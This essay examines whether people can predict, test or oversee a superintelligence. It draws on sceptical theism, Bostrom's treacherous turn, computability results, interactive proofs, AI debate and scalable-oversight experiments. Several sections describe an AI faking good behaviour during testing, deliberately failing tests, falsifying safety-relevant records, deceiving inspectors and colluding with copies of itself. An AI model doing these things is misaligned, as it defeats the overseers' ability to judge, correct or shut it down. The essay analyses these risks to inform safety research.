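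Sometimes an agent can't get the information it needs to make a prediction, however clever it is. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a ball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about 5. If the uncertainty starts at the size of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, then after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, to a couple of centimetres, roughly the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, so nobody can predict its path for more than 12 bounces. Even measuring it a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine bounces.

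*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out a more general version of this argument. Exact simulations quickly come to require too much computation, while errors build up in simplified ones, so beyond some point extra intelligence has limited benefit. This may well be true of forecasting next year's weather. The argument is less reassuring about what an agent could achieve, because an agent does not have to predict what it can control. A superintelligence that wanted the pinball to end up in a particular place could watch the ball and use the flippers, or pick it up.

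These limits also depend on our having the laws right. Arbital's contributors, whom Yampolskiy quotes, point out that people in the tenth century could not have predicted what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain. Our best-tested laws are presumably more reliable than tenth-century physics, but we know much less about human psychology, and a superintelligence might persuade people in ways we would never have thought of. Even if our laws are all correct, they allow an enormous number of things, so knowing that a superintelligence can't travel faster than light doesn't help much in predicting whether it will cut down the forest.

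### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

Yampolskiy offers a proof that superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can make such predictions.

This is essentially the argument about Deep Blue, and it needs the same qualifications about time and mechanical help. It also shows at most that nobody could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, not that any particular one is unpredictable. If a superintelligence wanted to keep its computers running and learned that a flood would destroy them tomorrow, we could predict that it would try to protect them without being superintelligent ourselves.

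Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says that the result concerns precise and consistent predictions of specific actions, and that it allows statistical predictions that are better than chance. His argument therefore does not defend Vinge's opaque wall. But he also concludes that unpredictability makes it impossible for AI ever to be 100 per cent safe. This conclusion needs further argument, because we could in principle establish that an agent was safe without predicting everything it will do. For example, we can know that a chess program will never make an illegal move without knowing which legal moves it will make. The undecidability theorems that Yampolskiy also cites do not supply the missing argument.

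Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some are so complicated that running the whole system seems to be the quickest way to find out what each cell will do. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these using simpler automata that ignored the small details.

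Insects can, roughly speaking, predict some of our behaviour. In an email discussion of Vinge's claim, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) considered the analogy that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects. Hal Finney pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, which protects them from people with nets, and that lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without understanding human society. He concluded that we too might predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour. That seems right, but insects acquired these habits through natural selection, in which the ones that behaved wrongly died, and we might not get as many attempts.

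*Predictable Artificial Intelligence (2023)* recommends predicting whether an AI system will perform well and safely instead of predicting everything it will do. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. One has trouble only on winding roads and another only in fog, while the failures of two others follow no simple pattern. Passengers would be much better off with the first two, because they could check the map or the weather and stay at home when the car was likely to fail. They would not need to predict when it would brake or change lanes.

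The same approach could work for a system that drove far better than any human, as long as people could tell a good trip from a bad one and had a record of many earlier trips. The approach would work less well in situations unlike those in the record. For example, a thousand safe trips in the rain would be fairly weak evidence about the system's first trip in snow.

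## Hidden reasons, deception and tampering

People can observe a superior agent accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion, because it may have reasons they cannot see or may be choosing what to show them. A long record of safe behavior is less reassuring if the agent has reasons to look safe while people are observing it. Philosophers of religion have argued about both possibilities for decades, and some of their arguments apply equally well to minds that are merely much better than ours.

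### Failing to see a reason

The philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that dies in agony in a forest fire, unseen by anyone. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would have allowed this only if it was necessary for some greater good or to prevent something at least as bad. Rowe could think of no such reason, so he inferred that there probably was none, and therefore probably no God. Philosophers call the step from "we see no reason" to "there is no reason" a noseeum inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see.

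Sceptical theists reject this step. They hold that our failure to see a reason God might have for allowing an evil is poor evidence that no such reason exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, atheists and agnostics can consistently agree with them about this.

The modern debate began with *The Humean Obstacle to Evidential Arguments from Suffering*, in which Stephen Wykstra (1984) proposed a general condition on claims about how things appear. The condition, called CORNEA (a loose abbreviation of "Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access"), allows someone to claim "it appears that p" only if they can reasonably believe that, if p were false, their situation would probably be different in some way they could notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives the example of looking round an office and seeing no elephant. We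 can conclude that there isn't one, because we would probably have seen it. But a doctor who picks up a needle from the floor and sees no germs on it can't conclude that it is clean, because a needle with germs on it would look the same.

Applied to the fawn, Wykstra's argument goes as follows:

1. We can claim that there appears to be no reason for the fawn's suffering only if we can reasonably believe that things would probably look different to us if there were one.
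2. God's wisdom would exceed ours roughly as an adult's exceeds a one-month-old baby's, so God could easily have a reason without our noticing any difference.
3. So we cannot claim that there appears to be no reason.

Most of the dispute is about step (2). A baby can't understand why its parents let a doctor hurt it, but good parents hold the baby while this happens. Rowe argued that God would similarly explain the suffering or at least comfort those who suffer. Michael Bergmann, another sceptical theist, replied that God might also have an unknown reason for staying silent. This reply is consistent, but a defender could say the same about almost anything God did or failed to do.

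Step (1) has critics as well. Justin McBrayer believes at three o'clock that his son is asleep, because the boy nearly always naps from two to four. McBrayer's evidence from earlier days would be the same if the boy were awake today, so CORNEA seems to forbid a sensible belief. Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of skeptical theism*, defended the condition by restating it in terms of probability, so that the evidence must have a probability below 0.5 if the claim is false. Merlussi and Miranda, in *What’s wrong with the counterfactual-based objection to CORNEA?*, reply that whether this avoids McBrayer's objection depends on a disputed theory of what "if" means.

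Likelihood ratios avoid this dispute because they don't need a threshold. If we would miss an elephant in the office one time in 10,000, not seeing one favours its absence by 10,000 to 1. If we would miss a divine reason for the fawn's death 95 per cent of the time, not seeing one favours its absence by only about 1.05 to 1 (1/0.95).

Rowe's defenders can point out that the world contains many apparently pointless evils. If we considered a hundred of them and our chances of spotting a reason for each were independent, finding no reasons would favour there being none by about 170 to 1. But God might keep reasons hidden as a general policy. The first few failures would then be evidence against a God who reveals reasons, and the rest would add almost no evidence.

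### How far the doubt spreads

The main objection to sceptical theism is that its doubts are hard to confine to evil. If God may have unknown reasons for allowing suffering, God may also have unknown reasons for deceiving us, for example by making a young Earth look old. Atheists can dismiss this possibility because they believe there is no God. Other theists can say that God would have no reason to deceive us, but sceptical theists cannot, because that would be another noseeum inference.

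Some sceptical theists answer that we can know how old the Earth is without first proving that nobody is deceiving us, just as we can trust our eyes until something suggests otherwise. This answer is less helpful for beliefs that rest entirely on God's word, such as belief in a blissful afterlife. Erik Wielenberg argued in 2010 that sceptical theists could not know such things, and *Erik Wielenberg's argument re sceptical theism defended and developed* (Law, 2014) supports him. McBrayer and Swenson replied that, other things being equal, God would tell us only the truth (quoted in *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response*, 2013). But we would need to know how often other things are equal, and sceptical theists say we cannot judge this.

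Wielenberg used to attribute the doubt about God's word to sceptical theism. In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, he instead attributes it to the vast amount of evil that nobody can explain, together with what he considers the Christian God's record of deception about future events. Believers will dispute that record, but this is a better kind of argument because it relies on evidence about one particular agent rather than on what any superior agent might conceivably do.

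Doubt may also extend to God's existence. *The Limits of Skeptical Theism* endorses an argument by Climenhaga (2025) about sceptical theists who say that we can't judge how probable the world's evils would be if God existed. We need that probability to work out how probable God's existence is, given the evils. So if we have no idea what that probability is, we should have no idea whether God exists either.

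The possibility of hidden reasons may affect moral decisions too. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, imagines a sceptical theist who finds a small child tied to a tree, bleeding and near death. Most people would think they should obviously help. But if God may be allowing the suffering for some greater good, a rescue might prevent that good. Some sceptical theists answer that God has commanded us to help people, which assumes that we can recognise God's commands. Others answer that the greater good might come from God leaving the choice to us, as a parent might let a child neglect homework so that the child learns responsibility. This answer seems more promising, because a rescue would not then prevent the good.

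The same problems arise for minds that are not divine. Suppose a superintelligence that manages a city's water supply closes a reservoir, and the engineers can find nothing wrong with the reservoir. Their failure to think of a reason for the closure, good or sinister, is poor evidence that there is none, since a much better mind would often have reasons they would miss. Sceptical theists can assume that God's hidden reasons are good because goodness is part of what they mean by "God". A superintelligence is not good by definition, so people who defend its strange decisions by appealing to its greater wisdom also need evidence about its aims.

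The engineers could ask a second superintelligence to explain the first one's decision, but they would then have to decide whether to trust the second. *Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025) similarly argues that any AI able to work out whether the world's evils serve some greater good would probably be as opaque to us as the world itself.

### Behaving well while weak

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains why testing an agent's behavior could fail to reveal its aims. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might want only to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose its developers keep it on an isolated computer and will release it only if it behaves well. If the machine understands this, its best way to make paperclips in the long run is to be helpful now.

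Bostrom called one possible scenario the treacherous turn. In the definition that the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world to suit its own goals.

While an agent still needs our trust, we should expect it to behave much the same whether its aims are good or bad. A bookkeeper who plans to empty the company's main account one day, for example, has as much reason as an honest one to get the petty cash right. Good behaviour in this period therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it much weaker evidence about the agent's aims than bad behaviour would be.

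Bostrom also described less obvious deceptions. A machine might deliberately fail some of the harder tests so that people would underestimate it. If it suspected that its developers were monitoring its internal workings, it might adjust its thinking accordingly. It might even let them shut it down, if it predicted that they would then build a slightly different machine with similar goals.

A treacherous turn is possible only if the agent wants something that it can get later but not now, expects to become more powerful, understands that people are judging it, and can hide its aims well enough to fool them. Some AI models can already tell that they are being tested. But a machine that cared only about finishing today's task would gain nothing by waiting, so evidence that its goals were short-term would be reassuring even if its good behaviour was not.

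Danaher argues that Bostrom reasons in the same way as the sceptical theists. They were answering Rowe, who inferred that evils which seem pointless probably are pointless. Bostrom is answering critics who infer that a machine which seems benevolent after many tests probably is benevolent. Both reply that a superior mind may have plans that its observable behaviour does not reveal. Danaher notes some differences. God is supposed to be maximally intelligent and powerful and to have created everything, but none of this need be true of a superintelligence. Also, the sceptical theists reject an inference from apparent evil, while Bostrom rejects one from apparent good.

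A more important difference seems to be that sceptical theists appeal to reasons we might be unable to understand, while the basic treacherous turn involves a reason anyone can understand. A paperclip-making machine would behave well during tests for the same reason a dishonest bookkeeper would. However, Danaher is right that Bostrom also warns of long-term deceptions we might never think of, and the parallel with sceptical theism is closer for those.

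If a sufficiently intelligent machine could hide its intelligence, Danaher argued, we would have to treat every AI system with deep and perhaps paralysing suspicion, because such a machine might already exist. He suggested in 2015 that Google's self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, might be biding its time. Häggström had been about to dismiss the parallel with sceptical theism, since sceptical theists think that we are ignorant now, whereas Bostrom was describing a possible future. Danaher's suggestion changed his mind. He called the parallel "highly worrying" and said that he did not know what to make of it.

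Danaher draws two opposite conclusions without choosing between them. One is that the treacherous turn leads to absurd beliefs, so Bostrom should abandon or revise the idea. On this view, it resembles David Hume's argument that we can't infer that the sun will rise tomorrow just because it always has, an argument we rightly ignore in everyday life. The other is that Bostrom is right but doesn't go far enough, and people should stop all AI research and hope that no existing machine is deceiving them. The benefits of AI would not refute this, because a machine could benefit people for years as part of a harmful plan.

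Neither conclusion seems to follow. The comparison with Hume fails because an agent with bad aims might have a motive to behave well until we trust it, and the sun has no such motive. The more alarming conclusion rests on treating a lack of evidence for safety as evidence of danger. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose that what people knew of Watson's design and computing power made the odds a billion to one against its being a secret superintelligence. Its good behaviour would not have changed those odds. For a machine that people already knew to be superintelligent, the starting odds would be far less comforting.

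### Three hundred clean tests

Good behaviour can still be useful evidence if deceivers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose inspectors think a system is equally likely to be honest or deceptive. An honest system never does anything suspicious, while a deceptive one slips in 1 per cent of tests, independently each time. A deceiver would then get through 300 tests without a slip with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.049, while an honest system would always do so. So 300 clean tests favour honesty by about 20 to 1 and raise its probability from 50 to about 95 per cent.

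If the tests were more tempting, so that a deceiver slipped in 5 per cent of them, about 60 would provide the same evidence. But honest systems make mistakes too. If an honest system did something that looked like a slip in 0.5 per cent of the original tests, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of a clean record, and the ratio for such a record would fall from 20 to about 4.5.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose that the 300 tests are really 10 scenarios with 30 slightly different wordings each, and that a deceiver that handles one wording correctly will handle the other 29. The inspectors have then in effect run 10 tests. A deceiver would pass them all about 90 per cent of the time, so a clean record is only about 1.1 times as likely to come from an honest system as from a deceiver, if both were equally likely before testing.

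A deceiver might also never slip. Suppose the inspectors think there is an even chance that a deceptive system would recognise and pass every test, and that otherwise it would have a 0.049 chance of passing all 300. The probability of 300 clean tests from a deceiver is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.049, or about 0.52, so an honest system is only 1.9 times as likely to produce that result. Another million clean tests could not raise this ratio above 2. If the inspectors were certain that a deceiver would never slip, the ratio would be 1 and they would learn nothing from clean tests.

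A perfect deceiver would also produce a clean record, so the inspectors need some reason beyond the record to think that a deceiver would sometimes slip. In all 300 tests, people could still switch the system off, and the inspectors can't safely change that. The tests therefore tell us little about what a deceptive system would do once people could no longer switch it off.

### Tampering with the instruments

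The inspectors in these examples could at least trust their own records. A powerful enough agent might alter the records, the instruments or the inspectors themselves. Mahner argues that science would be impossible if we could not exclude such interference.

Mahner uses a school experiment to argue that scientists must assume no human, alien or supernatural being is changing their readings, or their perception of them, by thought alone. Pupils put yeast into five test tubes of water with different acidities, add hydrogen peroxide, and measure how much oxygen each tube gives off in two minutes. They get the most at about pH 8. This tells them something about yeast only if nobody is tampering in this way. Otherwise they would be in the position that René Descartes imagined in the seventeenth century, when he supposed that a powerful demon was filling his mind with illusions.

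Mahner thinks this creates a paradox for anyone looking for evidence of a supernatural being. They would have to rely on instruments and senses that the being could have manipulated. They could assume that it doesn't interfere with experiments, but unless they can test this independently, Mahner regards it as arbitrary and made to save the argument.

Fishman and Boudry reply that a being with the power to interfere need not interfere all the time. If God last worked a miracle two thousand years ago, the yeast experiment would work perfectly well today. They consider the assumption that God constantly meddles as arbitrary as the assumption that God never does. They also don't think that discovering aliens who could tamper with our laboratories would end science. They agree that science would fail if the world were too irregular, but they argue that scientists can infer from their success that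 nobody has interfered much and don't have to assume in advance that nobody interferes. Boudry and colleagues had earlier conceded that people would have to give up on reliable knowledge of nature if the creator were whimsical and meddlesome.

This reply works well against an agent that interferes at random. If something spoiled one in a hundred chemistry experiments, chemists who repeated each other's work would keep getting conflicting results and eventually realise that something was wrong.

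Successful measurements are weaker evidence against tampering when the suspected tamperer has a motive. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 measurements a year, of which five bear on whether its superintelligence is planning to escape. If the superintelligence falsifies only those five, the other 9,995 will still come out as expected, and chemists elsewhere will get the same results. The laboratory's success with those 9,995 would be equally likely whether or not the superintelligence had falsified the five, so it is no evidence that the five are genuine. We also have a reason to suspect those five in particular, because we can guess which measurements a machine would falsify if it wanted to avoid being shut down, even though we may have no idea which ones an unknown god would disturb.

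Unlike Descartes's demon, a machine would have to reach each instrument, record or person by some physical route. The laboratory could keep paper records in a building with no network connection, or measure the machine's electricity use with an old mechanical meter. If the laboratory kept ten separate records, and the machine had an independent 90 per cent chance of altering each one unnoticed, it would have only about a 35 per cent chance of altering all ten unnoticed. But it might not need to alter any of them if it could bribe or deceive the person who compared them.

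## What a weaker checker can and cannot establish

People who can trust their instruments may still be unable to judge the work of an agent much cleverer than they are. Some computer scientists have argued that this is mathematically hopeless, because no procedure can work out what every program will do. Others have proved that a weak checker can confirm answers it could never have found, even when a cleverer party is trying to fool it. Both results are correct, and they conflict less than they seem to, because predicting what every program will do is a different task from checking a particular answer.

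### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell whether a given program will stop. For example, a few lines of code can search for three positive whole numbers such that the cubes of the first two add up to the cube of the third. The program will never stop, because no such numbers exist, but mathematicians took more than a century to prove that.

The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and always works out correctly whether the program will stop. Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such procedure. In modern terms, the proof goes roughly as follows:

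1. Suppose someone has written such a procedure, called H.
2. They could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs for ever. If H predicts that D will run for ever, D stops.
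4. H is wrong about D either way, so no procedure is right about every program.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that if a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it and others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

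Suppose the property is printing the word "fire". Given any program P, we can write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "fire". The new program prints "fire" if and only if P stops. A procedure that could always tell whether a program prints "fire" would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Similar constructions work for other properties of a program's outputs. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its number of lines, which anyone can count.

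### The argument that nobody could contain a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies these results to safety. The paper generously assumes that people have already defined harm to humans in a precise programming language. Containing a machine then requires a procedure that decides whether running its program in the current state of the world would harm anyone. A second procedure blocks the program if it would cause harm and lets it run otherwise.

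Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no procedure can always determine whether a program will harm people. Given any program, we can write a new one that runs it in isolation and then carries out a harmful act. The new program harms people if and only if the original one halts, so a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Since a superintelligence could run any program, they conclude that containing it is impossible in principle. They also infer from Rice's theorem that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

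Very little of this argument depends on superintelligence. An old laptop with enough memory can run any program, so by the same argument no procedure can decide, for every possible laptop program, whether it is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use smartphones every day without such a guarantee, but doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but the theorem does not show it. The same limit would also apply to a superintelligent checker, not just a weaker one.

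Their definition of containment is also very demanding, because the guard must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Airport security officers don't meet this standard, since they confiscate large bottles of shampoo without working out which ones are explosive. Similarly, a guard could allow only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness. If the definition of harm was right, this guard would never let a harmful program through, and the theorem implies only that it would also block some harmless ones.

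These theorems rule out a single procedure that works for every program, but they don't rule out a proof about a particular one. Fox makes this point about Rice's theorem, and an example that Alfonseca and colleagues used to show how hard containment would be now illustrates it well. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols on its tape before stopping, among all machines with a given number of states. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved which five-state machine was the busy beaver. The best candidate stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other machines appeared to run forever, and nobody could prove that they did. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled the question for every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the candidate was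 the busy beaver.

Engineers can also build a program so that it is easy to check. If they allow only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, they know the program will stop. In 2009 researchers in Sydney proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these methods work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence meant to deal with epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the world.

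This objection is more persuasive than the theorem, but it is a practical judgement and might be wrong. People also might not need a proof about the whole system. If a superintelligence managed a city's reservoirs, engineers could put a small program between it and the sluice gates to keep them from opening beyond a safe limit. They would need a proof only about that program and the equipment it controlled. The program would prevent one kind of flood, but it would not stop the superintelligence from persuading the engineers to remove the limit.

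Fox doubts that Rice's theorem applies to containment, because containment may depend on how a program produces its outputs as well as on what they are. For example, a program might write a secret in its working memory, erase it, and then give an innocent answer. Anyone watching the memory could learn the secret, so the program would not be contained, although another program with the same outputs might be. Fox makes a similar point about morality. If a driverless bus full of schoolchildren is heading for a cliff, a program that works out the right action too late is of little use.

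This objection seems less important than the others. Fox grants that containment is undecidable if, as Alfonseca and colleagues assumed, it depends only on outputs, and people worry mostly about harmful outputs. Fox also proves that some properties outside the scope of Rice's theorem are undecidable.

To find out whether a program will do something harmful in its next billion steps on a particular input, a guard can run a copy in isolation for a billion steps and look. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, but the guard needs about as much computing power as the program, which a weaker checker may not have. It would be much more useful to check the program's work without repeating it.

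### Checking an answer without being able to find it

In 2020 a team of computer scientists found the two prime factors of a 250-digit number. The work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the two factors and confirm the answer in a tiny fraction of a second, no matter who found them or why. Computer scientists suspect that checking is much easier than finding for many problems, but they have not proved it.

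Many true claims don't come with anything so easy to check. A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of dots with lines between some of them, such as a diagram of who knows whom in a village. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots of one can turn it into the other. If a superintelligence claims that two graphs are isomorphic, it can tell us how to rename the dots, and we can compare the lines one by one. If it claims that they are not isomorphic, it has no single renaming to show us. Two graphs with 60 dots each have about 8 × 10^81 possible renamings, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. (Computers can compare most graphs quickly by cleverer methods, so this is mainly a convenient illustration.)

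In the mid-1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found that a weak checker could test this claim by asking questions. Their method is an interactive proof, an exchange in which a checker with limited computing power questions a prover who may be far cleverer and may be lying. Each round has four steps:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The checker renames the dots of that graph at random and shows the result to the prover.
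3. The prover has to say which of the two graphs it came from.
4. The checker compares the answer with the coin toss, and rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

Suppose the first graph is a row of four dots, with a line between each dot and the next, and the second is a star, with lines from one middle dot to the other three. In the first round the coin selects the row. The prover sees four dots with unfamiliar names, none of which has three lines, and correctly answers "the row". In the second round the coin selects the star. The prover finds a dot with three lines and answers "the star". An honest prover can continue like this for as many rounds as the checker likes. The checker could have compared these two graphs without the prover, but tossing coins and renaming dots is still easy for graphs with thousands of dots.

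Suppose the prover is lying and both graphs are the same row of four dots, differing only in the dots' names. After the random renaming, the graph the prover sees is equally likely to have come from either one. Intelligence does not help, because the graph contains no information about the coin toss. The prover can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right each time, so its chance of passing k rounds is 2^-k. This is about one in a thousand after 10 rounds and one in a million after 20.

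The prover is therefore about a million times more likely to pass all 20 rounds if the graphs are different than if they are not. This likelihood ratio is far higher than the one clean safety tests provide when a deceiver might never make a mistake. It is higher because the right answer here depends on a coin flip that the prover cannot see.

The method requires the coin toss to stay secret. A prover who could see it through a camera, or predict the checker's random-number generator, could pass every round while lying. The checker also learns only that the graphs are different, not why.

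Interactive proofs work for far more than graphs. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that they cover every question a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. One such question is who would win a board game with perfect play, if the rules keep the number of moves reasonable. A checker who plays badly could in principle become almost certain of the answer by questioning an untrusted expert. However, the expert might have to do more computing than any physical machine, including a superintelligence, could manage. The question must also be mathematically precise, which excludes questions like "Will closing this reservoir be good for the city?"

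### Making two AI systems argue

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a related method for supervising AI systems smarter than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker system decides which has won. The researchers hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one.

Suppose a company has a million invoices, and the judge has time to look at only one. The first debater claims they add up to £50 million, and the second disagrees. The first debater must give separate totals for the first and second halves of the pile, and these must add up to £50 million. If the overall total is wrong, the total for at least one half is wrong too, and the second debater can point to it. The first debater must then divide that half in the same way. After 20 divisions there is only one invoice left, and the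 judge reads it.

The second debater leads the first to a single invoice. A first debater who was lying would end up defending a false figure for it, while an honest one would be right whichever invoice was chosen, so the judge gets the right answer about a million invoices after reading only that one.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play lets a judge with limited computing power settle any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory. This is the same large class of questions as in Shamir's result. A judge who read only one side's written argument could settle only questions whose answers are easy to check, as with the prime factors.

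Optimal play means that each debater always makes the best possible move, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the first debater is lying, and the honest second debater has a 95 per cent chance of spotting the false half at each of the 20 divisions. If a single mistake loses the debate, the honest debater would win only about 36 per cent of the time.

Arguments about subjects less clear-cut than invoices may be even harder to check. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can make a long argument that must contain a mistake, although neither debater can find it. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed forms of debate in which an honest debater needs only a modest amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with far more. This partly solves the problem, but only for questions that a modest amount of computing could answer.

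The theory also assumes that the debaters are trying to beat each other. Two copies of one superintelligence might prefer to agree on a false story, which would leave the judge no disagreement to investigate. Reducing a dispute to one small step also doesn't help if the judge gets that step wrong.

### Experiments on debate and other kinds of oversight

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods, such as debate, that are meant to let a weaker judge assess the work of a more capable system. In a 2024 study, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about long stories that the judges could not read. Weaker models acting as judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without the debate. Human judges chose it 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate.

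In the other study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. The judges did better after a debate than after hearing from one adviser who might have been told to defend the wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics and logic. These studies give some evidence that debate helps judges who lack information, but less evidence that it would help judges who are less intelligent than the debaters.

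Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the gap in ability affects oversight. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to prevent it. The first was the party game Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In the second, a judge decided a debate. In the third, one model hid a malicious feature in a computer program and another inspected the code. In the fourth, an AI tried to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tried to stop it, and a third model narrated what happened.

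Each model received separate ratings for deceiving and for guarding, calculated with the formula used in chess. These were compared with a rating of its general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. If two models are 400 points apart in general ability, voters are expected to prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

For a gap of this size, they estimated that oversight would succeed 13.5 per cent of the time in Mafia, 51.7 per cent in debate, 10.0 per cent in the code game and 9.4 per cent in the escape game. The debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time. In the other three games, players who acted at random would almost never win.

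These figures come from lines fitted to the results, and they already include some help for the weaker side. Engels and colleagues allowed for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Suppose that a guard would beat an equally capable opponent about ten times in eleven, and that skill at both roles rises in step with general ability. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, the guard's chance would fall to 50 per cent. One intermediate model would split that gap into two smaller steps, each with a 76 per cent chance of success, so both would succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four steps, each would have an 85 per cent chance, but all four would succeed only 52 per cent of the time, because every added step is another chance to fail.

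Some results are encouraging for weak checkers. In debates on questions that invite common misconceptions, judges with higher general ratings did better, but debaters with higher ratings were no better at misleading judges. In the code game, stronger models succeeded more often mainly because their sabotaged programs worked more often. When the sabotage worked, stronger models were no better than weaker ones at getting it past the inspector.

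We should be cautious about applying any of this to a superintelligence. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and they were deceptive only because the researchers told them to be. Describing an escape to a narrator is also very different from escaping. The experiments suggest that the success of oversight depends heavily on the task, so there is probably no single gap in ability beyond which it stops working.

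Even a high success rate might not be enough if people had to rely on it repeatedly. Engels and colleagues point out that the risks add up when every failure is permanent. If each use carried an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall to one half after about 69 uses.

### When there is no answer sheet

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer or had a rule for deciding who had won. For many important questions, researchers have neither. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody had carried out the proposed research, so the paper compared the models' preferences with those of experienced researchers.

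Baig and colleagues had a model write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers to score them, with four researchers scoring each one. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time.

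The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Even 60 per cent is not very impressive, because someone guessing on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent nineteen times out of twenty. These pairs were also not fully independent, since some proposals appeared in up to ten of them.

A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that both sides had too little chance to think. The reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, and more effort did seem to help Fable 5, whose score rose from 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting to 60 per cent at its highest.

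A more basic difficulty is that the test measures agreement with people. A model with much better judgement than all ten researchers would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them. A low score could therefore come from very bad judgement or, in principle, from very good judgement, and we could not tell which from the score alone.

Baig and colleagues found evidence that the models had judged badly. When they swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. The order should not matter whichever proposal is better, so a weak checker can look for such inconsistencies even when nobody knows the right answer. However, a superintelligence might be consistent and still mislead us.

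AI models have done much better on research that produces a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI system wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Nobody had to be as good a researcher as the model to establish this, because the experiments showed how well its ideas worked.

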